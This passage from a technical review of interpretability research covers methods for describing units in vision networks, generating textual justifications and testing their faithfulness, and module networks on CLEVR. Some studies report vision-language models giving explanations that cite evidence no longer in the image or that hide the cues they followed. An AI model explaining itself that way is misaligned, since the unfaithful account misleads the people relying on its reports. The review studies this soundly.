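LINE's main reported gain is on a test that generates pictures from each description. The score, AUC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than an ordinary image does. LINE averaged 0.95 across six networks, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. However, LINE searches for concepts whose generated pictures activate the unit, so this test measures almost exactly what LINE optimises.

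Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledged the problem and added a test on real images. They measured the correlation between each unit's activations and the scores that SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, gave the description for the same images. LINE again came first overall, but with an average correlation of only 0.047, against 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect. Even that lead is doubtful, because a software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on the two transformers. On the other four networks, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.058, slightly above LINE's 0.056.

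*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIEVE, a method that adds a step to reject bad descriptions. SIEVE first discards units without a clear preference, by comparing each unit's 99th-percentile activation with its median. It then groups the image regions that activate a unit most, so that a unit with several functions can get several descriptions, and uses CLIP to propose two concepts per group. Finally, it generates pictures of each concept and counts how many activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For unit 162, 98% of the pictures of "curly dense coat" passed this test, but only 26% of those of "small round beards" did, so the second description is probably wrong.

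On ResNet-50, SIEVE's average rate was 86.3%, about 1.5 times the 57.9% reported for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method. But SIEVE's average excludes every hypothesis that fell below the initial average. If three hypotheses had rates of 90%, 70% and 20%, dropping the third would raise the average from 60% to 80% without improving the other two. Without the verification step, SIEVE's rate was 72.9%, still well above CLIP-Dissect's. Rejecting poor descriptions is useful, but the comparison would be fairer if the other methods could reject theirs too.

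### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose 400 of 1,000 images show people. Of those 400, 10 show bow ties and another 30 show ordinary neckties. A unit is active on exactly the 40 images with ties, and most strongly on those with bow ties. A description's recall is the share of the images activating the unit that fit the description. Its precision is the share of the images fitting the description that activate the unit.

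| Description | Images that fit | Fit among the top 10 | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bow tie | 10 | 100% | 10/40 = 25% | 10/10 = 100% | 0.25 |
| Tie of any kind | 40 | 100% | 40/40 = 100% | 40/40 = 100% | 1.00 |
| Person | 400 | 100% | 40/40 = 100% | 40/400 = 10% | 0.10 |

Someone who sees only the ten strongest images cannot tell which of these descriptions is accurate. "Person" seems to fit because the 360 people without ties are not among the ten, and "bow tie" seems to fit because ordinary neckties activate the unit less and are also missing. Generating images from the descriptions would show that "person" is too broad, since most pictures of people would not activate the unit. It would not show that "bow tie" is too narrow, because nobody would generate an ordinary necktie to test that description. The main tests of MAIA, LINE and SIEVE have this weakness because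 they all use generated images.

The label tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, mentioned earlier, show how common the problem is. The researchers removed half of the correct labels in one test and doubled the number of labels by adding wrong ones in the other. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in both tests.

| Measure | Units whose score fell, half the labels deleted | Units whose score fell, labels doubled |
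|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Difference in average activation with and without the concept | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, with half the images from the top 0.2% | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Correlation passes when the images are a random sample but fails when half of them are the images that activate the unit most strongly. Rare concepts cause many of the other failures. If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, a description that wrongly includes a second image still matches the unit on 99.9% of images, so plain accuracy hardly changes.

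Random deletions are cruder than real mistakes, but when the researchers tested broad descriptions using real categories, such as "animal" for "dog", the results were almost the same. They also tested the measures on units whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67, where 1 means that every correct description outranks every incorrect one.

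### The crowdsourced comparison of 2025

Calculating the correlation requires knowing whether the description fits each image, including those that barely activate the unit. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that paying three people to check all the images would cost about $600 per description. They reduced the cost to $0.72 by showing two raters 90 images each.

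They did so mainly by showing raters the most informative images more often. These were images with unusual activations and a high probability, estimated with SigLIP, of fitting the description. To avoid bias, they gave these images less weight in the calculation, so an image with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much.

They also had to allow for mistakes, since raters were wrong about 13% of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of images and both raters say that it is present. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are right is

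(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

So even after two positive ratings, the concept is more likely absent than present. Treating every rating as correct would produce many false positives for rare concepts.

The study compared five methods on 100 units from each of two networks trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a transformer. The table shows average correlations based on the human ratings, with the same 1% starting assumption for every image.

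| Method | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| INVERT, which searches class labels | 0.126 | 0.077 |

Linear Explanations, the weighted sums of concepts described earlier, came first in both networks even with a single concept. Some gaps between methods are small compared with the standard errors, which range from 0.009 to 0.018, and several of the researchers had helped develop the leading methods. Still, the result fits their explanation that Linear Explanations was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. MILAN was left out of the human study because it had scored poorly in an automated comparison (0.092 for the ResNet and 0.019 for the transformer).

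Even the best result, a correlation of 0.178, is weak, since whether the description fits an image accounts for about 3% of the variation in the unit's activation. Rating errors probably lower the figure, and one short phrase cannot describe a unit that responds to several things. Still, a description that sounds exact may be a poor guide to how the unit behaves on most images.

MAIA's result matters because MAIA is expensive to run. Oikarinen and colleagues paid about $65 to describe 100 of the 2,048 units in that ResNet layer, so describing all of them would cost about $1,300. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan et al., 2025) counts 352,256 units in the part of LLaVA 1.5 that it studies, which would cost about $229,000 to describe at the same rate. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao et al., 2026) calls such agents too expensive for a full set of units. It suggests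 first selecting the few dozen units that a task needs, then having a person check the agent's descriptions.

### Guarantees and stability

A description can also fit one collection of images by chance. In December 2025, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on this error. For a measure based on simple agreement between unit and concept, the following bound holds for all candidate concepts at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

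error ≤ √( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

C is the number of candidate concepts and n is the number of randomly drawn images. With 3,000 concepts, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the error is at most about 0.011. But for IoU, only images where the unit is active or the concept is present count towards n. With 500 such images, the bound rises to about 0.11, and an error that large could easily change which of two rare concepts ranks first.

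Yan and colleagues also measured how stable the labels were. They resampled the original images 100 times, allowing repeats, and ran the labelling method on each sample. They then built a set of labels, adding the most frequent first, until it covered at least 95 of the runs. If the runs gave "tie" 70 times, "collar" 26 times and "chin" 4 times, the set would be "tie, collar". On ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable and concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect produced words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", but it sometimes found concepts that Network Dissection had missed.

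They prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept, but only if that concept is among the candidates and fits the unit better than the others by a clear margin. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images. Agreement across runs guards against sampling errors, but it doesn't show that the vocabulary contains the right concept. If the vocabulary has no word for ties, for example, the method may return "collar" in all 100 runs.

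### Describing a unit and explaining a decision

These evaluations test how well a description predicts a unit's activation, not how that activation affects the network's output. To explain the network's decision on a particular image, one also needs to know how active the unit was on that image and how the output would change if its activation changed.

Some of the same researchers tested this second link separately. Ji and colleagues found a ResNet-50 unit that responded to cats' eyes, and switching it off mainly reduced accuracy on cat categories. Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA on a network that had learned to recognise four dog breeds partly by their backgrounds. From 50 informative units, MAIA chose 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. A new classifier using only those units reached 83.7% accuracy on images with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1%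 for the original network and 75.7% for 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method. The improvement shows that MAIA's experiments identified useful units, but it does not show that MAIA described them accurately.

Free text can also express relations that the AND, OR and NOT formulas could not, such as "a sphere to the left of a small gray cube". A MAIA-style experiment could test that description by moving the cube to the other side of the sphere and checking whether the unit's activation falls.

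## Sentences that justify a decision

A description of a unit applies to many images, but someone who asks why a network called a bird a western grebe wants a reason specific to that image. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a deep network to write such reasons, which they believed was the first to do so. They distinguish introspection, which explains how a network reached its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification, which describes how the visible evidence fits the output ("because it has red eyes"). They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who know little about vision networks. Most later systems also produce justifications, and their main weakness follows from that choice.

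### A generator for bird species

A justification has to be true of the image and distinguish the species from others. "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" may describe a western grebe correctly, but it also fits a Laysan albatross. A definition of the species distinguishes it from others but may not be true of the image. Many downy woodpeckers have a red spot on the head, but the one in the photograph may not.

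The system starts with a bird classifier that is right 84% of the time across 200 species. Two stacked LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, take the classifier's image features and predicted species and write the sentence one word at a time. At each step, the first LSTM reads the previous word, and the second combines the first's output with the image features and species to give every possible next word a probability.

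Training minimises

−log p(human sentence | image, species) − λ × E[p(species | generated sentence)]

The part before λ is small when the generator assigns high probability to what people wrote about the image. The part after λ trains the generator to produce sentences that distinguish the species. A separate classifier predicts the species from the generated sentence alone, and the generator's reward is the probability this classifier assigns to the correct species. E is the average over sentences the generator might produce, and λ sets the balance between the two parts.

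Choosing a word is a discrete step, so ordinary backpropagation cannot pass through it. The researchers instead used REINFORCE, which multiplies the gradient of a sampled sentence's log-probability by the sentence's reward. Suppose that for a bronzed cowbird "a black bird" gets a reward of 0.05 and "a black bird with a red eye" gets 0.60. The second sentence then has twelve times the weight in training, so the generator learns to mention the eye.

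The training data contained 11,788 photographs with five sentences each. People had written these sentences as descriptions, not as reasons, and the sentence classifier could identify the species from only 22% of them. Hendricks and colleagues compared the full system with four reduced versions using CIDEr, which measures overlap with human sentences and gives more weight to unusual phrases. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five versions' sentences for each of 91 images, with 1 as the best.

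| Version | Uses image | Uses species | Rewarded for distinguishing | CIDEr | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | 56.7 | 2.78 |
| Definition | No | Yes | No | 43.8 | 2.92 |
| No reward | Yes | Yes | No | 44.7 | 2.97 |
| Description | Yes | No | No | 42.0 | 3.11 |
| No species | Yes | No | Yes | 51.9 | 3.22 |

The full system came first on both measures, but the bird watchers preferred it only slightly, since random ranking would give an average rank of 3. Their second choice was the version that doesn't use the image, so they seem to have cared mostly about whether a sentence included the right features for the species.

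The species label can also override the image. When the researchers gave the generator a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", it described "a small bird with a red belly and a blue head". *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) added a "phrase-critic" to catch such errors. The system samples 100 candidate sentences, splits them into phrases such as "red beak", and uses another network to find the image region that best matches each phrase. The critic then scores how well the phrases and regions fit together. It learned this from correct sentences paired with altered ones, in which "yellow belly" might become "yellow beak".

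When people checked the results for 2,000 images, the critic had raised the share of sentences with no wrong phrase by eight to ten percentage points, from about 52%. However, the network that finds the regions is separate from the bird classifier, so the critic tests only whether a sentence is true of the image. A true sentence may have nothing to do with the classification. The 2018 paper acknowledges this and calls its explanations "rationalizations".

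### Human reasons for answers to visual questions

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected two datasets of justifications written by people. VQA-X has 41,817 justifications for 32,886 question-answer pairs. It excludes questions that a young child could answer, because simple answers, such as that a banana is yellow, are hard to justify. ACT-X has 54,090 justifications for photographs of 397 activities. Annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because…" without naming the activity. For some images, other annotators outlined the regions that best justified the answer.

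Their system, PJ-X, uses an attention map to answer the question. It then computes a second attention map from the image, the question and the answer, and an LSTM generates the justification from the features this map selects. The second map is meant to point to the evidence.

For 1,000 correctly handled examples from each dataset, three people compared the generated sentence with a human-written one without knowing which was which. The table shows how often a majority found the generated sentence at least as good.

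| Version | CIDEr, VQA-X | CIDEr, ACT-X | At least as good, VQA-X | At least as good, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 73.4 | 58.7 | 45.1% | 38.2% |
| PJ-X without the pointing map | 66.3 | 33.3 | 40.1% | 21.4% |
| PJ-X trained on image descriptions | 36.2 | 20.3 | 34.5% | 22.9% |
| The 2016 generator | – | 12.4 | – | 17.4% |

Training on reasons works better than training on descriptions. The pointing map also agreed with the human outlines better than the map used for answering did, with rank correlations of 0.34 versus 0.22 on VQA-X and 0.39 versus 0.01 on ACT-X. Park and colleagues count this as a success, but it should also worry anyone who wants a faithful explanation, because PJ-X bases its answer on the map that agrees less with the human outlines and computes the pointing map afterwards.

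They also tested whether explanations help people detect errors. Participants saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, and guessed whether the system had answered correctly. Their accuracy rose from 57.5% without an explanation to 70.0% on VQA-X, and from 51.5% to 80.5% on ACT-X. These gains are large, but the explanation often reveals the system's answer. If the text describes someone vacuuming and the correct activity is something else, the reader can tell that the system was wrong without learning why.

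### A good reason for an answer that came from the grass

Suppose a network answers "What animal is this?" with "cow" whenever grass covers more than half the image, and with "dog" otherwise. A generator trained on human justifications then writes a reason for the answer.

| Image | Network's answer | Generated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cow in a meadow | Cow | It has horns and an udder |
| Cow on a beach | Dog | It has four legs and a tail |
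| Horse in a meadow | Cow | It has horns and an udder |

For the cow in the meadow, the stated reason is true of the image, distinguishes cows from dogs and refers to the right object. The phrase-critic would score it highly and most people would accept it, even though the network would have answered "cow" if the cow had been removed from the image.

Training makes this outcome likely because hardly anyone justifies "cow" by mentioning grass. If 95 out of 100 people mention horns and one mentions grass, the generator minimizes its average penalty by giving these reasons probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01. The penalty is then −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 for a training sentence that mentions horns and −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 for one that mentions grass. The generator therefore learns to produce what a person would say in support of the answer, and training it on more human justifications would improve this skill without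 making its explanations more faithful.

Some human justifications are so predictable that a model could generate them with little use of the image. *e-ViL* (2021) gives the example of "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" as the reason for "surfing". It compared four systems on VQA-X, a set of film stills, and its own dataset, e-SNLI-VE, which has over 430,000 examples, each with an image, a statement that may or may not be true of it, and a reason. Annotators answered each question themselves and then judged whether the explanation justified the answer. "Yes" scored 100, "weak yes" 67, "weak no" 33 and "no" 0.

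| Source of the explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| People | 79.3 |
| e-UG, the language model GPT-2 with detailed image features | 68.5 |
| RVT, GPT-2 with little image information | 62.8 |
| Wu and Mooney's system | 60.1 |
| PJ-X | 59.2 |

RVT beat two systems that had much more information about the image, apparently because GPT-2 writes convincing sentences. *e-ViL* also found that automatic measures such as CIDEr correlated at most 0.293 with the human scores across the three datasets, so higher CIDEr scores are weak evidence even of plausibility. *e-ViL* leaves faithfulness to future work.

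Larger datasets do not necessarily contain better explanations. Kabir and colleagues list VQA-E, which has 270,000 automatically generated explanations. *e-ViL* reports that human judges found only 66.5% of VQA-E's own explanations supported the answer. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) proposed scoring explanations for "visual fidelity" and "contrastiveness", which resemble the two requirements from 2016.

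### Using the features behind the answer

Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, object that PJ-X produces "post hoc justification" that does not follow the system's actual processing. Their system divides the image into up to 80 objects, and the VQA network gives each an attention weight. The explanation generator then uses the objects' features, scaled by those weights.

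They also filter the human justifications used for training. Grad-CAM estimates how much each object contributed to the answer, and how much it contributed to the generator's probability for the human sentence. The system compares the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Take the answer "surfing", with made-up contributions:

| | Surfer | Board | Wave | Similarity to the answer |
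|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "surfing" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | – |
| Reason that mentions the surfer | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Reason that mentions the waves | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

The cutoff is 0.3, so the system would discard the reason about the waves. This filter, together with removing questions that the network had answered wrongly, left about 15,000 of the 29,459 training justifications. An additional loss then raises the similarity for the remaining ones. Finally, the system links nouns in its sentence to objects in the image, on average 1.6 per explanation.

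Wu and Mooney checked the links with LIME, which finds the most influential objects by switching off random sets of them and fitting a weighted sum to the resulting scores. The table shows how closely LIME's top two objects resembled those linked to words.

| Training justifications | CIDEr | Match with LIME | Grad-CAM similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.8 | – | – |
| 15,000 chosen at random | 83.4 | 0.601 | 0.38 |
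| 15,000 left after filtering | 85.1 | 0.651 | 0.45 |
| Filtered, with the additional loss | 86.7 | 0.705 | 0.56 |

All four versions beat PJ-X, which scored 71.3 on CIDEr in this comparison. In a separate study of 1,000 explanations, about 70% of ratings were positive, both on whether the highlighted regions supported the answer and on whether they matched the linked words.

The LIME result is better evidence of faithfulness than the Grad-CAM similarity, because training directly increases the Grad-CAM similarity. But the LIME score of 0.705 is hard to interpret, because a different object with similar features, such as another surfer, gets partial credit. The score therefore does not mean that 70% of the objects agree.

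Giving the generator the VQA network's features would not be enough in the cow example. The features can describe both the cow and the grass, so the generator could use the cow's features even when the answer depends on the grass. Even without the cow's features, it could guess "horns" from the word "cow".

Linking words to regions helps more, because it produces a testable claim. If "horns" is linked to the cow's head and removing the head leaves the answer unchanged, the explanation is suspect. But agreement on the region does not confirm the reason, because a network that recognises cows by their brown patches relies on much the same region that a sentence about horns would be linked to. The filter also depends on Grad-CAM, which agreed only weakly with occlusion in the tests described earlier.

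*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) uses a similar comparison for models that write both the answer and the explanation. Its measure, CC-SHAP, calculates how much each image patch and word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then scores the similarity between the two sets of contributions from −1 to 1. A high score shows that the same inputs influenced both texts, though possibly in different ways.

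Other researchers avoid human justifications altogether and build the text from features that affect the classifier's output. When a network recognises a cat, an older method of this kind may produce "cushions", because cushions fill much of the picture. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) first isolates the features that matter for the decision, and gets "whisker spots". *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) measures the influence of each candidate text on the prediction. A directional derivative is

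[S(f + εv) − S(f)] / ε, for very small ε

where f is the image's features, v is the direction in feature space that corresponds to a concept, and S is the class score. For the cow network, "grass" should get a high value and "horns" a value near zero, which is the right result. Like other gradient methods, though, it can miss a feature once the score has stopped rising.

### Editing the evidence that an explanation cites

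One can also change the image and see whether the answer and the explanation change accordingly. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, do this for vision-language models in five steps:

1. The model answers a question about an image and explains its answer.
2. A language model lists the visual details that the explanation cites.
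3. An image editor changes one of these details.
4. Software checks that the change is mostly confined to the right region.
5. The model answers and explains again, and a language model judges whether both texts fit the edited image.

In one example, a model's explanation cited the strings of a racket. After the editor replaced them with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and its explanation still mentioned strings. The test does not require every answer to change. A car without headlights is still recognisable by its tyres and windscreen, so the model can answer "car" again and pass, as long as its explanation no longer cites the headlights.

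Ding and colleagues tested six models on 300 questions, with up to two edits per question. Each score is the share of edits after which both the answer and the explanation were consistent with the image.

| Model | Everyday scenes | Driving | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
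| Pixtral-12B | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

Explanations failed more often than answers, so models sometimes corrected the answer but still cited evidence that was no longer there. The automatic judgements seem fairly reliable. Two people agreed on 88 of 100 edits, and the automatic verdict matched theirs on 83 of those 88. However, using a different language model as the judge lowered Gemini's overall score from 0.60 to 0.54, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier.

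A failure shows that the model has cited something that is no longer there. Ding and colleagues stress that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency. In the cow example, the network still answers "cow" if the editor removes the horns. A generator that looks at the image could switch to "because it has an udder" and pass, since the edited animal is still a cow. The test would never remove the grass, because it changes only what the explanation cites.

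Researchers can find causes that an explanation leaves out only by changing things it does not mention. Some plant a misleading cue in the input and check whether the model follows it and reports doing so. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) tested vision-language models with cues in the image, in the text and in both. Adding a misleading text cue could lead models both to acknowledge cues more often and to make more of the errors the cues suggested. A model that mentions a cue may therefore still be following it.

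Editing the image is particularly useful for questions with several sub-tasks. A sentence can express a relation that a heat map cannot, such as "there is a red sphere to the left of the small gray block". But given the answer "yes", a generator can copy most of that sentence from the question. The sentence therefore hides the shortcut described earlier, in which a network merely looks for spheres anywhere, while removing the red sphere from the image would expose it.

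### Predicting what the network will do

If explanations help people understand a network, they should also help people predict its behaviour. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 280 online workers. Each worker saw one question, such as "What room is this?", with 100 different images. Some predicted whether a VQA model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. After each guess on the first 50 images, some workers learned what the model had done.

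On the remaining images, this feedback raised workers' accuracy at predicting the model's failures by 13 percentage points, from 62.7%, and their accuracy at predicting its exact answers from 21.3% to 51.1%. Workers noticed, for example, that the model was bad at counting and usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?".

Explanations made no statistically significant difference, whether workers saw them with feedback, without it or only during the first 50 images. The study tested attention maps, Grad-CAM and bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers, but not generated sentences. It could have missed small effects because the workers were spread over many conditions. The heat maps did contain useful information. A small network that predicted failures from the question and Grad-CAM maps was right 73% of the time, compared with 65% when it used ordinary image features instead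 of the maps. People apparently couldn't extract that information by looking. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that when they tried the task themselves, they easily saw patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

More recent work on text-only language models suggests that sentences do not solve this problem. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models tried to predict how two others would respond to altered inputs. Before any special training, the two models' explanations did not improve the predictions. After the two models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. An earlier study by Mayne and colleagues had found a benefit, possibly because it used different tasks.

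Convincing sentences can also do harm. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) simulated clinical decisions with participants who included medical experts, and found that written explanations made them rely far too heavily on the system's advice. Combining the explanations with heat maps could make them helpful. Explanations were most useful when their correctness matched that of the advice, so that a bad explanation accompanied bad advice. If a generator writes a good reason for every answer, users can't use the quality of the explanation to spot bad advice.

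## Modular networks on CLEVR and the case against a single heat map

Hu and colleagues claimed in 2018 that a single heat map "may not tell the full story" for questions with several sub-tasks, but they ran no experiment on heat maps to support this. Their argument is still strong, and a simpler pair of questions makes it clearer.

### Same objects, opposite answers

In a scene with one sphere to the left of one block, the answer to "Is the sphere left of the block?" is "yes", and the answer to "Is the block left of the sphere?" is "no". Both answers depend on the positions of both objects, so a faithful map of the relevant objects highlights the sphere and the block for either question and cannot show which relation the network computed. Adding a map of the important words, as Goyal and colleagues did, may not help, because the two questions contain the same words.

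A single map also leaves out the order of the steps, as do the unit labels discussed earlier. It cannot show whether a network found the gray block or the spheres first, because the same objects matter either way.

A single heat map also hides intermediate results. In the five-object scene described earlier, the network selects everything to the left of the block, including the small gray cylinder B, and then keeps only the spheres. If a map highlights B faintly, the viewer can't tell whether the network selected B and then dropped it or partly confused it with the block.

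Finally, the map does not show the type of operation. In that scene, "Are there any spheres to the left of the block?", "How many spheres are to the left of the block?" and "What colour is the sphere to the left of the block?" all depend on the block and sphere A, but the answers are "yes", "1" and "red".

The heat maps for two such questions could differ, with the sphere brighter than the block for one question and dimmer for the other. But the viewer would need a rule for reading "left of" from brightness, and none of the methods described so far provides one. The sphere might also be brighter simply because it is larger. This limitation does not show that the map is wrong, since a map that highlights both objects may accurately show where the evidence was.

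The same gap appears with photographs. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) describes a VQA model that answered "pickup" when asked what kind of truck a picture showed. It was a dump truck, and the model's attention map correctly highlighted it. Across the test data, the rank correlation between the model's maps and maps of where people had looked was 0.32 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones. Selecting the most informative part of the model's attention raised the first figure only to 0.35 and left the second at 0.31. A map on the right region was therefore almost no evidence that the answer was right.

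### Neural module networks

Neural module networks, the built-in alternative mentioned at the start, make the steps visible. A question's layout is the arrangement of modules used to answer it. Early versions on CLEVR needed expert layouts for training, which researchers derived from the dataset's programs. Without them, a network has to learn which modules to use while the modules are still learning their tasks. Choosing a module also causes the same backpropagation problem as choosing a word in the bird-sentence generator.

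Hu and colleagues' network, Stack-NMN (stack neural module network), avoids the discrete choice by running every module at every step and averaging the results. The table compares it with three other networks. The first is the 2017 network from *Learning to Reason*. The second is from *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017), and nearly all its modules share one generic design. The third is TbD-net, from *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018), whose modules mostly exchange attention maps.

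| Network | CLEVR accuracy with expert layouts | Without expert layouts |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Reason* | 83.7% | 69.0% |
| *Inferring and Executing Programs* | 96.9% | Training failed |
| TbD-net | 99.1% | Not possible |
| Stack-NMN | 96.5% | 93.0% |

The need for layouts is smaller than the table suggests, since the second network reached 95.4% accuracy with programs for only 18,000 of the 700,000 training questions. Layouts made little difference on photographs, where the questions depend more on recognition than on long chains of steps. Stack-NMN answered 66.0% of the questions in the first large VQA dataset correctly with layouts and 65.5% without them. The 2017 network answered 64.9% correctly.

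### How Stack-NMN selects a module

Stack-NMN stores its intermediate results as attention maps in a stack, where a module can take only the top map and put its own result on top. At each step, a controller computes two sets of weights from the question and from the words it emphasised in the previous step. One set covers the words of the question, and the other covers the modules:

w = softmax(g(u))

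Here u is the controller's summary of the question and the previous step, g is a small network, and the weights w add up to 1. Every module then runs on its own copy of the current stack. The next stack is the weighted average of the results:

new stack = Σₘ wₘ × (stack produced by module m)

Suppose `find` has a weight of 0.98 and `transform` has 0.02. If `find` gives the block an attention of 0.9 and `transform` gives it 0.1, the new value is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.884. The network also averages the pointers that mark the top of each stack, then sharpens the result to keep it close to a single position. All these operations are differentiable, so backpropagation can train the controller and the modules together from the answers alone.

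The modules differ in what they take from the stack:

- `find` takes nothing and produces a map of the places that match the emphasised words.
- `transform` takes one map, adds up the image features under it, and uses the sum and the words to produce a map of somewhere else.
- `filter` takes one map, runs `find`, and keeps the smaller of the two values at each position.
- `answer` takes one map, adds up the image features under it, and combines the sum with the words to score the possible answers.
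- `compare` does the same with two maps, for questions such as whether two objects have the same colour.

The stack matters most for `compare`, because the network has to keep the map of one object while it looks for the other.

### The gray-block question, step by step

Hu and colleagues show Stack-NMN using `find`, `transform`, `filter`, `filter` and `answer` for the gray-block question. The table applies these steps to the earlier scene, which contains, from left to right, a sphere (A), a cylinder (B), the small gray block (C), a large cube (D) and another sphere (E). The attention values are idealised, and real ones would be less clean. The stack starts with one map that gives every position equal attention.

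| Step | Module | Words with most attention | Attention on A, B, C, D, E | Stack afterwards, bottom first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find` | small gray block | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | Uniform map, map of the block |
| 2 | `transform` | left | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | Uniform map, map of the region to its left |
| 3 | `filter` | any spheres | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Uniform map, map of sphere A |
| 4 | `filter` | are | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Uniform map, map of sphere A |
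| 5 | `answer` | any spheres | No new map | Uniform map |

At step 3, `filter` first detects spheres everywhere, which gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. It then takes the smaller value at each position. This removes cylinder B, which is not a sphere, and sphere E, which is not to the left of the block. Sphere A remains, and the answer is "yes".

A single map of the relevant objects would highlight A and C. The sequence also shows that C came first and that B was a candidate for one step. If the network took the shortcut of checking for spheres anywhere, E would still be highlighted before the last step, so the sequence could expose that too. It would also distinguish the two questions about one sphere and one block, since `find` would start from a different object in each.

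The sequence still doesn't show everything the network did. CLEVR's program uses separate functions for size, colour and shape, but `find` handles all three at once, so we can't tell whether it checked each one. The second `filter` has no counterpart in the program. Its word, "are", names no visible property, so the step may do nothing, but the name `filter` doesn't show that.

Every module runs at every step, but the displayed module mostly determines the output. After training without expert layouts, the average spread of the weights was equivalent to putting more than 98% on one module, and with expert layouts, more than 99.99%. When Hu and colleagues forced all the weight onto the top module, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.0% without layouts and from 96.5% to 94.8% with them. The remaining weights therefore affected a few answers.

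### Gradient maps for single steps

One could also keep an ordinary feature-based design and compute a gradient map for each step. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* took a related approach. Its modules pass on feature maps with too many channels to view as one picture, so its maps show the size of the gradient of the answer scores with respect to the final feature map. In its examples, swapping one module for another, such as "left" for "right" or "and" for "or", changed both the map and the answer. The paper concludes that the modules "do in fact perform their intended functions".

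These examples show that the swapped modules affected the output, but not that each module does what its name says. If the "left" module selected only spheres to the left, instead of everything to the left, replacing it with "right" would still change the map and the answer.

Mascharka and colleagues found a different problem when they applied gradient maps to a step in the middle of a layout. In their example, a module network locates a brown cylinder and then reports either its colour or its size. Changing only the reporting module altered the gradient map for the locating step. They conclude that such maps "inappropriately depend on downstream modules".

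A small calculation shows how this happens. Let h₁ and h₂ be the locating step's outputs at the cylinder and at a patch of background, with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. Suppose the answer score is 3h₁ when the next module returns colour and h₁ + 2h₂ when it returns size.

| Later module | Output of the locating step | Gradient at the cylinder | Gradient at the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports colour | 1, 0 | 3 | 0 |
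| Reports size | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |

The locating step produced the same result both times, but the gradient map for the size question highlights the background. By the chain rule, this gradient includes the derivatives of every later step. This is expected, because the output's sensitivity to an intermediate result must depend on what the later modules do. A gradient is therefore a reasonable tool for seeing how the final answer depends on a step, but not for seeing what that step produced. Mascharka and colleagues illustrate the effect with a single example and do not measure its frequency or size.

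### Maps that the network itself uses

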